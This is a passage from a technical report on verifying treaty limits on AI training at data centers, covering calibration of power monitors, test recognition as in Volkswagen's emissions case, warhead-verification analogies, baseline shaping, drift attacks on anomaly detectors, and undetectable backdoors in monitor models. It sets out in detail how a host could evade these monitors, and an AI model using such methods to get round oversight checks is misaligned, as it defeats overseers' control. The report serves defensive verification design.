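The same arithmetic gives the number of positive controls to run. If a monitor missed 5 percent of disguised training runs, it would have only about a 5 percent chance of catching 59 in a row. Catching all 59 would therefore be good evidence that it misses fewer than 5 percent. That evidence would apply only to training disguised in the ways the inspectorate tried.

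The agreement would need an exemption for these controls. At the speed and utilization assumed earlier, a one-day training run on 1,000 chips performs about 3.5 × 10^22 operations, less than 1 percent of the 5 × 10^24 in the month-long example. The inspectorate could train a public model and erase it afterwards.

### Timing and memory challenges

A challenge workload is only useful if it runs on the machine that the inspectors drew, and at that machine's normal speed. Monfared and colleagues studied how an outsider might check this when the host could have modified both the computer and the chip. They send the chip a puzzle containing fresh random numbers, check the answer, and time the response. They built four kinds of puzzle.

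| Puzzle | What the chip must do | What can delay the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hash search | Try inputs until a scrambling function produces a sufficiently small number | Other work competing for the chip's processors and memory |
| Delay function | Square a large number repeatedly, using each result in the next step | Other work on the chip's general-purpose processors |
| Matrix multiplication | Multiply very large tables of numbers | Other work on the circuits that do most AI computation |
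| Memory test | Process a large block of random data already stored in the chip's fast memory | Moving the block elsewhere to make room for another job |

They ran language models alongside the puzzles on two Nvidia chips, the older T4 and the H100. Larger models generally delayed the answers more. For the memory test, they stored 60 gigabytes of random data on an H100. Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data were in the host computer's memory instead, a difference they describe as trivial to detect. A model with 72 billion parameters did not fit on the chip beside the random data and pushed some of it out, which also caused a visible delay.

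Each of the other three puzzles, when run continuously, increased power use and slowed the chip's ordinary inference. The memory test arrived at random moments within a two-minute window and had almost no effect on speed, but its data took up most of the chip's memory, so it is impractical on a chip serving a large model. It would suit machines that the host has declared idle, since a host secretly training on them would have to keep the test's data in place and work in the remaining memory.

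For calibration, a timed puzzle could show whether the host had slowed the chip during a challenge workload. A fixed calculation takes longer at a lower clock speed, so inspectors could compare the time with that of a reference chip of the same model. This use is an extrapolation that Monfared and colleagues did not test, and they left setting thresholds and measuring error rates to future work. The language models in their experiments were running inference, so the results do not show that a delay can distinguish inference from training.

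Their method for tying an answer to the hardware relies on small rounding differences, which can identify a chip's model but not the individual chip. They consider it acceptable for an identical chip to answer, but a treaty inspectorate could not, because the host might use a spare chip to answer the puzzles while the chip being inspected does something else. Inspectors would need seals or a physical inspection to confirm which chip produced the answer.

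### Volkswagen's emissions software

Calibration can fail completely if the host knows when it is happening. Volkswagen exploited this weakness in American emissions tests. Regulators tested cars on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still. One standard American test lasts 1,877 seconds and follows a published pattern of speeds over about 11 miles. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, explains that publishing the conditions made the tests fair and repeatable but also allowed software to recognize them.

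Volkswagen's software recognized the official emissions test from steering-wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The car ran its full pollution controls during the test, but the controls were less effective in normal driving. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* says that about 590,000 cars in the United States were affected and that they emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard.

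The evidence came from road tests by Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), reported in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. They fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on highways, in cities and in the mountains. Two of the cars passed the official test in a California laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times. The third met the standard on the road except on a mountain route, where it emitted about ten times the limit. Thompson and colleagues did not name the manufacturers and limited their conclusions to the three cars. West Virginia University later identified the two worst performers as Volkswagens in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015).

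Real driving is harder on an engine than a gentle laboratory test, so higher emissions on the road did not prove cheating. Daniel Carder, one of the investigators, said he would not have been surprised by a difference of 3 to 4 times (West Virginia University, 2017). Differences of 15 to 35 times stood out. An inspectorate would need to know how much site offsets vary among honest data centers before it could call an offset suspicious.

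Better laboratory instruments would not have helped, since the cars' emissions really were low while regulators measured them. Contag and colleagues instead examined the engine-control software. They searched 926 versions, spanning eight years, and found possible cheating code in 406. They also found that the Fiat 500X used a timer to switch its behavior. A treaty inspectorate probably could not search a host's software so freely, and the host could change the software afterward.

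A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA warned manufacturers in a letter that it might add tests under any conditions a driver could reasonably encounter (Bunker 2015, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*). These would supplement the standard tests, which remained useful for comparing cars.

### Checks that look like ordinary operation

A data center's operator can recognize a test more easily than a car's software can. The staff know when inspectors arrive, who submitted each job, and which program the job runs. If the challenge workload is a well-known public model that the facility never otherwise uses, a simple script could detect it and turn up the pumps.

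The inspectorate can remove many of these clues. Its jobs can use the facility's everyday software, enter through the same queue as ordinary jobs, and vary in length and size as those jobs do. If an operator sells inference to the public, the inspectorate can buy it through ordinary customer accounts and send a known number of requests. It can also rent chips from operators that offer them. These methods are inferred from the Volkswagen case and would not work at a closed government facility with no outside customers.

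Continuous recording also helps expose a host that turns up its cooling only for tests, because the sealed meters will show a jump as each test begins and a drop as it ends. The host could hide these changes by keeping the cooling high for hours before and after each test, but if tests were frequent and randomly timed, it would have to do so almost continuously. If it kept the cooling high permanently, the calibration would be correct.

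The inspectorate can then compare the offsets it measures in announced and unannounced tests. With 16 pairs of each kind and a standard deviation of 4 points, each offset has a standard error of 1 point, and their difference has a standard error of √2, or about 1.4 points. If extra cooling added 15 points during announced tests, the difference would be more than ten standard errors from zero. To keep it within two standard errors, the host would have to limit the distortion to about 3 points, which would raise the monitor's miss rate only from 0.6 to 2.9 percent. The comparison fails if the host also recognizes the unannounced tests.

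Positive controls are especially hard to conceal. Where an agreement forbids all training, the host can assume that any training it is not doing itself belongs to the inspectorate. The inspectorate should therefore avoid relying on announced training runs for the offset. It can check whether the readings from those runs agree with an offset measured on inference jobs that the host did not recognize as the inspectorate's, allowing for any normal difference between training and inference.

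### The search for a genuine warhead

Nuclear arms control has a related problem with obtaining a trustworthy reference. If a future treaty required states to dismantle warheads, inspectors would have to confirm that each item presented as a warhead was real without learning its secret design. One method measures the radiation from a warhead known to be genuine and compares every later item with that record, or template. If the host supplies a fake as the reference, identical fakes will pass. Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, call the authenticity of the reference item the method's most fundamental challenge.

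Inspectors could instead choose the reference from weapons in service. *Verifying the Authenticity of Nuclear Warheads Without Revealing Sensitive Design Information* (a 1991 workshop paper) proposes visiting a deployment site at short notice, selecting warheads at random, and sealing them in tagged containers for the journey. To defeat this, the state would have to keep many fakes on its own missiles. The paper warns that the state could still replace 10 or 20 percent of the warheads due for dismantlement with decoys, and that sealing every warhead would be tedious. It recommends taking a small random sample instead, to establish a radiation fingerprint for that type of warhead. By the earlier formula, if 20 percent of the deployed warheads were decoys, a random sample of 14 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

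*Scientists developing a novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (Greenwald, 2013) describes a protocol, designed by researchers at Princeton, that also protects the warhead's secrets. Inspectors fire neutrons at an object and count those that reach detectors on the far side. Beforehand, the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count chosen so that a genuine warhead will bring the total to an agreed number, and the inspectors see only that total.

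Suppose the agreed number is 1,000 and a genuine warhead adds 400 counts, so an honest host preloads each detector with 600. A fake adds 500, so a cheating host preloads one detector with 500 and the other with 600, hoping the first will go behind the fake. But the inspector decides on the spot which detector goes with the reference warhead and which with the item under inspection. If the inspector swaps them, the genuine warhead gives 900 and the fake 1,100. Ignoring random variation in the counts, the host has a one in two chance of escaping detection each time. Over ten independent trials, its chance falls to about 1 in 1,000.

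Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, propose another way to stop a host from changing its account later. The host records a secret template on a punched card, and a reader displays the card's hash, a string of characters that would change if anyone altered the card. This commits the host to the template without revealing it. Inspectors then select a reference warhead, perhaps straight from a missile, and test whether it matches. Glaser and colleagues acknowledge that a host might hide radiation sources nearby to disturb the calibration, much as a data center could run its pumps. As a partial remedy, they propose letting inspectors see the count in the energy range where a known calibration source dominates.

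### What carries over to live workloads

Choosing tests on the spot works well for computers. The host could review and approve a library of 200 challenge programs in advance, and inspectors could decide at the last moment which programs to run on which racks. They could also swap the power meters on two racks. A host that had altered one rack or one meter would not know where to put the altered one. The swap would not reveal extra cooling across the whole building, because that would affect every rack.

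Committing in advance is just as easy to copy. Before the inspectorate draws its sample of machines, the host can hand over a hash of its complete machine list and job records. If the host later edits either to suit the sample, the hash will no longer match.

A genuine reference is harder to find for a data center than for a warhead. Inspectors have reason to believe a deployed warhead is real, because a state that depends on its missiles for defense would endanger itself by filling them with fakes. The closest equivalent in a data center is a service with paying customers, who would notice if it stopped. But the host could serve those customers from another site during calibration at modest cost. A warhead also remains the same object after inspectors seal it, whereas a host that runs a genuine workload this month can run a different one next month.

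Inspectors could copy the inference software from a randomly chosen machine in service, record the copy's hash, and keep it at the facility under two seals, one belonging to each side. Later challenge workloads could use that exact copy. The inspectorate would then have a trustworthy record of how one program behaves on the host's machines, but not of how often the host normally runs it, which is also part of the baseline.

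### The host's objections

A host's strongest objection is likely to be about secrecy, because it would not want foreign software on machines that hold its most valuable models. Published code and public models reduce the risk of a leak, and the host could disconnect and wipe each machine before a test, but those precautions also warn it that a test is coming. Having the host approve a library of programs in advance is a reasonable compromise, because it can study every program without learning which one will run or when.

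Sensors raise a more lasting concern because detailed power readings might reveal something about the host's own models. At Rokkasho, the IAEA could consult sensitive design documents that stayed in the plant under both IAEA and state seals. A compute inspectorate could likewise keep raw readings on site and send out only alarms and estimated offsets. Disputed alarms would then be harder to investigate from abroad, but inspectors could return to open the records.

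The facility would lose little computing time. If the inspectorate runs 32 jobs to estimate the offset and 59 positive controls, each for an hour on an eight-chip machine, the tests take 728 chip-hours. That is about 0.02 percent of the 3.36 million chip-hours a 5,000-chip facility has in a four-week calibration. A day-long control on 1,000 chips would take another 0.7 percent. Clearing customers' work off the machines could take up more computing time than the tests, particularly if inspectors gave no warning, so the treaty would need to limit the number of interruptions.

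Equipment and staff are a bigger expense. Rokkasho has more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras. Ehinger and Johnson report that adding tamper protection to equipment already installed raised costs significantly, and that inspectors spent a great deal of time reviewing camera footage. They recommend separate instruments for the operator, the state and the IAEA wherever possible, although the IAEA had originally hoped to save money by sharing them. Separate instruments at every site would be too expensive under an agreement covering hundreds of data centers, but new facilities could include sealed meter cabinets and spare power connections from the start. At older facilities, the inspectorate could begin with the clusters best suited to large training runs.

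## Testing a supplied baseline before accepting it

An inspectorate that cannot run a full calibration at every site will sometimes have to judge a baseline the host has already recorded. It may not be able to tell from the readings whether the host ran its heavy jobs honestly, but it can measure how much cheating a monitor trained on those readings would miss. That amount does not depend on the host's intent, so the inspectorate can reject a baseline as too permissive without accusing the host of dishonesty.

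### The largest violation that would pass

The tolerated violation is the largest prohibited workload that a monitor with a given baseline would pass without an alarm. To measure it, the inspectorate calibrates the monitor on the host's data, then tests it on recordings of the site's ordinary work with known training runs added. The training recordings come from the outside reference and are corrected for the site offset. The inspectorate starts with a small run and tries larger ones until the alarm sounds. These tests don't use the host's chips, so the inspectorate can try thousands of variations. It can confirm a few with positive controls on site.

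"Pass" needs a precise meaning, because a run just below the threshold will set off the alarm in some hours and not in others. One possible definition is the largest week-long run with an even chance of finishing without an alarm. If p is the chance that a single hour passes, and the hours are independent, then

p^168 = 0.5, so p = 0.9959

With a scatter of 5 points, an hour's reading stays below the threshold with that probability when the facility's average reading is 13.2 points below it. In the power example, the honest baseline gave a threshold of 70, so the facility could average 56.8 percent of rated power, only 1.8 points above ordinary inference. The shaped baseline, with heavy jobs in a fifth of the hours, raised the threshold to about 93.5, so the facility could average 80.3 percent, which leaves room for a full covert training run.

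| Share of heavy hours in the baseline | Threshold | Extra load tolerated for a week, in points of rated power | Operations in that week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 1.8 | 2 × 10^22 |
| 5% | 78.4 | 10.2 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| 10% | 84.5 | 16.3 | 2.0 × 10^23 |
| 20% | 93.5 | 25.3 | 3.1 × 10^23 |

The last column assumes a site with 5,000 chips, where each percentage point of rated power runs 50 chips at the speed and utilization used earlier. The threshold rises by a third between the top and bottom rows, while the tolerated violation grows fourteenfold. An agreement would probably state its limit in operations, so negotiators can compare the last column directly with the treaty text.

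The table counts only training added to the site's normal work. A host that turned some customers away could train on the freed capacity without raising the power reading. A real test therefore has to use every signal the monitor records, and its training examples have to include runs that displace inference. Four tolerated weeks in a row would have only a 1 in 16 chance of passing without an alarm, so the inspectorate should also repeat the calculation for the run length that most concerns it.

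The result also depends heavily on which training recordings the inspectorate uses. Kimpson added training to the data from which the detector learned what normal work looks like, but not to the data that set the alarm level. When training made up 7 percent of the data the detector learned from, it flagged none of a separate run of ordinary training but still flagged every window of a run that used the lighter kind of fine-tuning. An inspector who tested only with light fine-tuning would therefore have passed a monitor that missed ordinary training, the main threat.

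Detection margins can be narrow even with a good baseline. Kimpson's detector scored each window, with higher scores for work less like the declared jobs, and flagged any score above a threshold of 0.629. The lowest score from the best-disguised training run was 0.658. Resampling the two recordings used to set the threshold gave values from 0.545 to 0.641. An inspectorate should likewise repeat its own measurement with resampled data and judge the baseline by a result near the unfavorable end of the range.

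Counting false alarms cannot replace this test. Kimpson's contaminated detector raised fewer false alarms than the clean one, so a low count is not evidence that a detector works.

### Comparison with unannounced recordings

The tolerated violation shows how permissive a baseline is but not whether it describes the site's usual work. The inspectorate can test that by recording some hours on its own meter, without warning, and comparing them with the host's data.

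Statisticians call this a two-sample test. A common version, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, works out the share of readings below each level in each sample and finds the largest gap between the two shares. With n readings in one sample and m in the other, a gap is larger than chance would produce 95 percent of the time if it exceeds about

1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m)

Suppose the host supplied 672 hourly readings, a fifth of them from heavy jobs that it has since stopped running. The largest gap between the supplied and unannounced samples should be about 0.20. With 100 unannounced hours, the formula gives a threshold of 0.146, so the inspectorate would probably notice. If heavy jobs filled only 5 percent of the baseline hours, the expected gap would be about 0.049. That is below the threshold however many unannounced hours the inspectorate records, because the threshold never falls below 0.052.

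A test of only the high readings does better. In that baseline, 5.6 percent of the hours read above 67.5, the midpoint between inference and training. If the baseline were representative, the chance that none of 59 unannounced hours would read above that level would be only about 3 percent. If the host has gone back to ordinary inference, the chance is 69 percent. The inspectorate should therefore compare the high readings separately, since they have the most influence on the threshold.

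These calculations treat each hour as independent, but a job that runs for six hours produces six similar readings. If the correlation between one hour and the next is 0.8 and fades steadily over longer gaps, 672 consecutive readings estimate the average only about as precisely as 75 independent ones. The inspectorate gets more information from single hours on many different days than from one long visit.

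Large samples create a different difficulty, because with millions of windows from thousands of chips, almost any two honest months will differ by a statistically significant amount. Kimpson fitted a baseline to about four minutes of one session of text generation. That baseline flagged 11 percent of the rest of the session and 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days, though nobody was cheating. Even among idle windows, the full detector flagged 0.1 percent one day and 9 percent the next. An inspectorate needs to know how much honest sites vary from month to month, and should react only to differences larger than that.

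The comparison detects a host that ran the heavy jobs to shape its baseline and then stopped. It misses a host that keeps running them until the unannounced recordings are over, or that learns when those recordings take place.

### Models that vote on one another's data

The host's data can also provide a check on themselves if the shaping was confined to part of the calibration period. Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, in *Casting out Demons*, developed a method for cleaning the training data of detectors that look for attacks in computer network traffic. They cut the record into short slices of time and fit a separate small model to each. Every model then labels every item in the record as normal or abnormal, and the share of models that call an item abnormal is its score:

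score = number of models that label the item abnormal ÷ number of models

The method removes items that score above a cutoff V and trains the final detector on the rest. Another version gives more weight to the votes of models trained on more traffic. The method works only if each attack poisons less than a fraction 1 − V of the models. With a cutoff of one half, each attack must be absent from more than half the slices.

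Cretu and colleagues used about 500 hours of traffic and found that slices of three to five hours worked well. Cleaning the data raised the average detection rate about fivefold for the two detectors they tested. They assume attacks are rare and bunched in time, as when a computer worm spreads for a few hours before administrators stop it.

In the power example, the inspectorate could fit 28 models, one for each day of a four-week baseline, and have them vote on which readings to remove. Suppose the host ran its heavy jobs nonstop for six days. The models for the other 22 days would each have a threshold near 70 and flag a reading of 80 as abnormal, giving it a score of 22/28, or 0.79. The vote would remove almost all the heavy hours and bring the final threshold back close to 70. But if the host ran heavy jobs for about five hours every night, each daily model would have a threshold near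 93.5, and the vote would remove almost nothing. Splitting the record by time of day would make the nights stand out, but it would also single out an honest company that processes records every night.

Even a correct vote can remove honest work from the baseline. Cretu and colleagues want to discard rare but harmless traffic because it is a poor guide to how a network normally behaves. But a data center might run a lawful job only at the end of the month, and deleting it would trigger an alarm every month. Inspectors would do better to ask the host to explain the hours the vote flags than to delete them.

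For attacks that persist through most of the record, Cretu and colleagues propose that sites exchange models of what each has found abnormal. If data that look normal at one site match another site's abnormal model, someone inspects those data. An attacker would then have to fool every site at once. A state could do this more easily than an outsider because it may control all the data centers on its territory, so the exchange would have to include sites in other countries.

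A classifier trained on the inspectorate's outside reference could also screen the host's recordings for signs of training. Kimpson tried two classifiers, fitted to the recordings that Gargiulo and Kulp published. The first, fitted to examples that included disguised training, caught all three runs in which training shared the chip with inference, but it also flagged every window in which a language model was only reading prompts. The second, fitted without disguised examples, flagged 2.4 percent of those lawful windows but completely missed the hardest of the three runs. Inspectors could use either classifier to find questions to ask the host, but neither could settle whether a baseline was clean.

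### Removing one block at a time

A baseline whose threshold depends on a few days of data is fragile, even if those days are genuine. The inspectorate can check for this by recalculating the threshold with each block of data left out in turn.

Suppose the host packed all its heavy hours into the last week of a four-week baseline. Leaving out that week lowers the threshold from 93.5 to 70, while leaving out any other week raises it to about 98, so the last week needs an explanation. If the host instead spread the heavy hours evenly over the four weeks, removing any one week does not change the threshold.

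Grouping the data by type of job can expose what grouping by week misses. When the inspectorate leaves out every hour of overnight document processing, the threshold in the evenly spread case also drops to 70. It then knows which job the permissive threshold depends on, and can ask how long that job has been running and who uses the results.

In one of Kimpson's experiments, a detector trained only on text generation had an alarm level of 0.569 when Kimpson set it with recordings of the same work. Adding recordings of an idle chip raised the level to 0.786. Detection of runs in which training shared the chip with inference then fell from 100 percent to zero, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes of training hidden in a day of inference. Recalculating the alarm level without the idle recordings would have revealed the problem. Those recordings were innocent, but they were used to set the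 alarm level without also being used to train the detector. A large change in the alarm level under this test therefore shows that a baseline is unsafe to use, but it doesn't establish the host's motives.

Leaving out one block of the baseline at a time would miss small, scattered contamination. If a host took the 18 windows of training that hid a disguised run from Kimpson's detector and spread them evenly over ten blocks, about 5 percent of the remaining windows would still contain training whichever block was left out, and the alarm level would hardly change. Using a closely disguised run to measure how large a violation the monitor tolerates would reveal the weakness however the host had arranged the data.

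### Records kept for other purposes

Telemetry from the calibration period cannot show what the site did the year before, but records kept for other reasons may, as fuel costs and maintenance records did for the two paper mills.

Electricity bills are the easiest to use. Suppose the data center has a rated power of 10 megawatts. Over four weeks, it would use 3,696 megawatt-hours at an average of 55 percent of rated power and 4,032 at 60 percent. Ordinary growth or hot weather could explain that 9 percent rise. A monthly total also doesn't show the wider spread of readings, which caused most of the increase in the threshold. But many large customers also pay a charge based on their highest demand in the month. In the example, that peak would rise from about 7 megawatts to more than 9, which is much harder to attribute to the weather.

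Customer usage can reveal inference the host moved elsewhere during calibration. If customers paid for as many tokens as in earlier months while traffic in and out of the building fell by a third, another site was probably serving them. Invoices are usually organized by customer, not by building, so the inspectorate would also need records showing where each request went.

Job logs link the readings to specific jobs. Each hour of heavy use should match a job with an owner, a program, data and an output that somebody wanted. The inspectorate can check whether the same job ran in earlier months and whether it continued after calibration. A large simulation that ran only during the calibration weeks would be suspicious, though research projects sometimes run only once.

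A state could forge all these records, especially if it owns the electricity company. But the forgeries would have to agree with one another and with copies outside its control, such as invoices held by foreign customers. Records from before the treaty negotiations began are the most valuable, because the state had less reason to shape them then. It might still have started shaping them earlier, though, and a new data center has no history to examine.

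### A proposal to audit how companies use compute

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a more systematic use of job logs. They want AI companies to slow the development of more capable models by moving compute to other uses, such as serving customers, and to prove it with audited disclosures. Each company would log all its work in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour), along with the user, chip type and time. Inference entries would also give the model, the number of tokens and whether the results were used in training. Research entries would identify the code and datasets.

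The company would then sort its jobs by whether they help make models more capable, estimate how much compute stood idle, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them. The company would also describe publicly a random sample of, say, 30 projects it had classed as not improving capabilities, drawn in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of that compute were misclassified, 30 independent draws would have a 96 percent chance of including some of it. Readers would still have to recognize the misclassified project from the company's description.

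Dean and Larsen argue that this basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to get around it. Executives might lie, staff might conspire without their knowledge, or companies might use compute outside the accounts or class capabilities research as something else. Dean and Larsen worry most about the last two, which need no explicit deception. People working under a cap have reason to describe borderline projects in the most convenient way, and Dean and Larsen concede that capabilities work is hard to define precisely. The logs would also lack transcripts of inference for customers whose data the company has agreed not to keep.

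Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a developer can evade nearly any restriction on AI research by doing the prohibited work on compute that nobody is effectively monitoring. An accurate log of the declared machines cannot rule that out.

Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even under significant adversarial pressure. That figure is their judgment, not an error measured in an audit that somebody tried to cheat. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) say that they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail. They discuss a cap of 15 percent. If the error is a share of all compute, a company that reported using 15 percent for capabilities work might really be using 21 percent, still far below the 64 percent in their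 illustrative disclosure.

The same error would be more serious under a limit on the size of training runs. The 5,000-chip facility in the earlier example performs about 5 × 10^24 operations in a month, and 6 percent of that is 3 × 10^23. The worst baseline in the table above would hide a week of training at 80 percent of rated power, which uses about as many operations. A treaty audit would also lack one of the proposal's main safeguards. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through channels that punish misreporting, such as financial disclosures, so that directors have a reason to check the figures themselves. A state that had decided to cheat could protect its company from those penalties.

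Regular logs would still help the inspectorate judge a baseline. If a company had published its compute use every two weeks for a year, a burst of document processing in the calibration month would stand out against the earlier reports.

### Backdoors in a model someone else trained

The tests so far assume that the monitor's model was trained honestly on the data. A model trained by the host or its contractor may contain a backdoor, a hidden way to make it give a chosen answer. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no practical test will find.

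In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on every test the bank runs. But the company keeps a secret key that lets it work out a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last few digits of the amount requested, that makes the model approve it. In a data center, the equivalent would be a slight, deliberate pattern in the power draw that makes the monitor score training as inference.

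Goldwasser and colleagues give two kinds of construction, one of which adds a hidden check to an existing model. The check uses a digital signature, the method software uses to confirm who sent a message. The model behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature. Without the key, someone who can only run the model cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the clean version. An inspectorate that measured the tolerated violation of such a model would get an entirely reassuring result, because none of its training recordings would contain the signature.

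The other construction stays hidden even when an inspector examines the whole model. Many learning methods make random choices during training. The dishonest trainer follows the agreed method on the agreed data but replaces the random numbers with specially chosen ones that look random. An inspector who sees the finished model, the training data and these numbers still cannot detect the substitution in any practical amount of time. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two fairly simple types of model, but it is not yet known how far such attacks extend to other popular methods.

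No inspection of the finished model can rule out such a backdoor, so the inspectorate should train the model itself, using its own random numbers. If the host insists on taking part, the two sides can generate the numbers jointly. Each side picks a number in secret and commits to it by giving the other its hash. Then both reveal their numbers and add them, keeping only the last digits. As long as one side chose at random, neither can control the result. Goldwasser and colleagues mention this kind of protocol. They also mention having the checking party supply the random numbers, or making the trainer prove that it drew them properly.

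Kimpson's detector combines 500 randomly built decision trees, and Kimpson used a fixed random seed, which makes the research easy to repeat. In an inspection, a host that knew the seed could rebuild the exact detector and adjust its baseline until the detector missed the violation it planned. The inspectorate should therefore collect the data before choosing the seed at random.

Simple monitors avoid much of this problem. A threshold set at the average plus three standard deviations involves no random choices, and either side can recalculate it in seconds. Fresh random numbers do not protect against a shaped baseline. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors made by poisoning the data would probably be detectable, because statistical methods can find the traces the poisoned examples leave. Those methods help little when the host has filled its whole baseline with real readings of lawful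 work.

Two other studies, neither of which tested telemetry, give more reason not to rely only on screening the data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned training data for a language model can pass a screening monitor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean data does not always dilute poisoned data and can strengthen its effect.

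### Accepting, tightening or recording again

The inspectorate now has to choose between accepting the baseline, accepting it with a lower threshold, and asking for a new recording. It needs two figures fixed in advance, ideally in the treaty: the largest violation the parties will tolerate, and the number of alarms inspectors can investigate. The rule could be:

1. Accept the baseline if its tolerated violation, plus a margin for uncertainty, is below the limit and no other test has left an unexplained discrepancy.
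2. If the tolerated violation is too large, lower the threshold until it meets the limit. Accept the baseline with that threshold if the site's lawful work would set off no more alarms than inspectors can handle.
3. Record again if the lower threshold would cause too many alarms, or if the host cannot explain a conflict with the unannounced recordings or its business records.

Suppose the limit is 10^23 operations a week and inspectors can investigate ten alarms a week at the site. If the site offset is estimated with a standard error of 1 point, the margin needs to be about 2 points, or 2.4 × 10^22 operations. The honest baseline in the earlier table allows about 2 × 10^22 operations, so it passes easily. All three baselines with heavy hours exceed the limit, and inspectors would have to lower the threshold to 74.5 for each.

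If the heavy jobs continue, the site with 5 percent heavy hours would set off about seven alarms a week at that threshold, which the inspectors can manage. The sites with 10 and 20 percent would set off about 15 and 29, so those two hosts would have to record again. A host that ran its heavy jobs only to shape the baseline would set off fewer alarms, because those jobs would have stopped. But its baseline would no longer hide covert training, which at 80 percent of rated power would raise an alarm in about 87 percent of hours at the lower threshold.

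This rule mostly burdens honest hosts that have a lot of heavy work. Repeating the recording would give the same result, because the work is real. Such a host could instead move its heavy jobs to a separate group of machines with their own meters, so that the rest of the site gets a threshold near 70. The inspectorate could then examine that smaller group closely and require access to the code that runs there.

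The treaty should also limit the number of attempts. If a bad baseline has a 20 percent chance of being accepted each time, a host allowed three independent tries has a 49 percent chance of getting one accepted. The inspectorate should keep every rejected recording and judge each new one against all of them, so that a host cannot discard its failures and submit whichever month looks best.

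## Slow drift and the rules for updating a baseline

An inspectorate cannot rely on an accepted baseline forever, because the data center changes and a monitor with a fixed baseline will raise more and more false alarms. But if the monitor keeps updating its baseline from data it recently accepted as normal, the host can carry out a drift attack, moving toward a violation in steps too small to set off the alarm. The attack can begin years after calibration, even if the host supplied honest data for the first baseline.

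### Why a baseline goes out of date

Operators replace chips with newer ones that may draw a different share of their rated power on the same job. They also install new AI models and new software that packs more requests onto each chip. A chatbot company that wins customers in another time zone will have a second daily peak. None of these changes breaks an agreement that allows inference.

In the one-signal monitor, honest inference averages 55 percent of rated power with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the alarm level is 70 percent. If business growth raises the average to 60 percent, false alarms increase from about one a month to almost four a week. At 65 percent, there are about 27 a week.

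*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) cites a case from a small water-treatment plant built for research. The plant's behavior changed so much between two recordings that a detector trained on the older data was useless on the newer. Kimpson's baseline for text generation, fitted to a single session, went out of date within days.

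Workload classifiers may need fewer updates, since Gargiulo and Kulp found that theirs worked well on AI models it had not been trained on. The inspectorate can also update a classifier with its own reference recordings, so the host cannot influence the update. An anomaly detector, however, has to learn the site's ordinary work, which only the host can supply.

### How far accepted readings can move the center

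In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) worked out how fast a drift attack can proceed against a simple detector. The detector averages past readings to get a center and accepts any new reading within a fixed radius of it. With a center of 55 and a radius of 15, it accepts readings from 40 to 70. It updates the center with each reading it accepts and discards the rest.

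Discarding rejected readings prevents any reading that sets off an alarm from affecting the center, but the host can still move the center toward the violation by placing every reading at the edge of the accepted range on that side. Kloft and Laskov prove that no other accepted reading moves the center farther in a single step.

The speed of the attack depends on how the detector treats old data. One method keeps the weight of each new reading fixed, as if the detector always remembered n readings:

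new center = old center + (reading − old center) / n

A reading at the edge lies r above the old center, so it raises the center by r/n. After i such readings the center has moved by i × r/n. If D is the distance moved, measured in radii, then

D = i / n, so i = nD

Another method keeps all past data, starting from n honest readings. Each new reading then counts for less than the one before, and the steps shrink to r/(n + 1), r/(n + 2) and so on. Their sum is at most r × ln(1 + i/n), so the number of readings the host needs is at least

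i = n(e^D − 1)

Covert training in the example averages 80. For the monitor to accept a reading of 80, the center has to rise from 55 to 65, or two thirds of a radius. If n is 1,000 hours, this takes the host about 667 hours (four weeks) with the fixed weight, or about 948 hours (just under six weeks) if the detector keeps every reading. The site's readings would rise from 70 in the first hour of the attack to 80 by the end.

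| Distance to move the center, in radii | Hours needed with a fixed weight | Hours needed if all data are kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 667 (4 weeks) | 948 (6 weeks) |
| 1 | 1,000 (6 weeks) | 1,718 (10 weeks) |
| 2 | 2,000 (12 weeks) | 6,389 (38 weeks) |
| 3 | 3,000 (18 weeks) | 19,086 (2.2 years) |

Keeping all past data makes the host's effort grow exponentially with the distance it must move the baseline, but this helps only if the violation looks very different from normal work. On a power meter alone, the two look too similar. Additional signals increase the distance. In the earlier example with power and outside traffic, covert training lay at a Mahalanobis distance of 11.2 from an honest baseline, with an alarm level of 3. If the inspectorate kept the original correlation fixed, the host would have to move the center 8.2 units, or about 2.7 radii, to avoid an alarm. That would take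 about 16 weeks with the fixed weight and 20 months with all data kept.

A long memory also makes the monitor slow to adapt to honest change. After a year of operation, n is 8,760 hours, and the attack on the power meter would take about 49 weeks. But if an honest site's average rose by 10 points and stayed there, the center would take nine years to come within 1 point of the new level. Kloft and Laskov observe that keeping all past data defeats the purpose of a detector that learns as it runs. They suggest a large but limited memory as a compromise.

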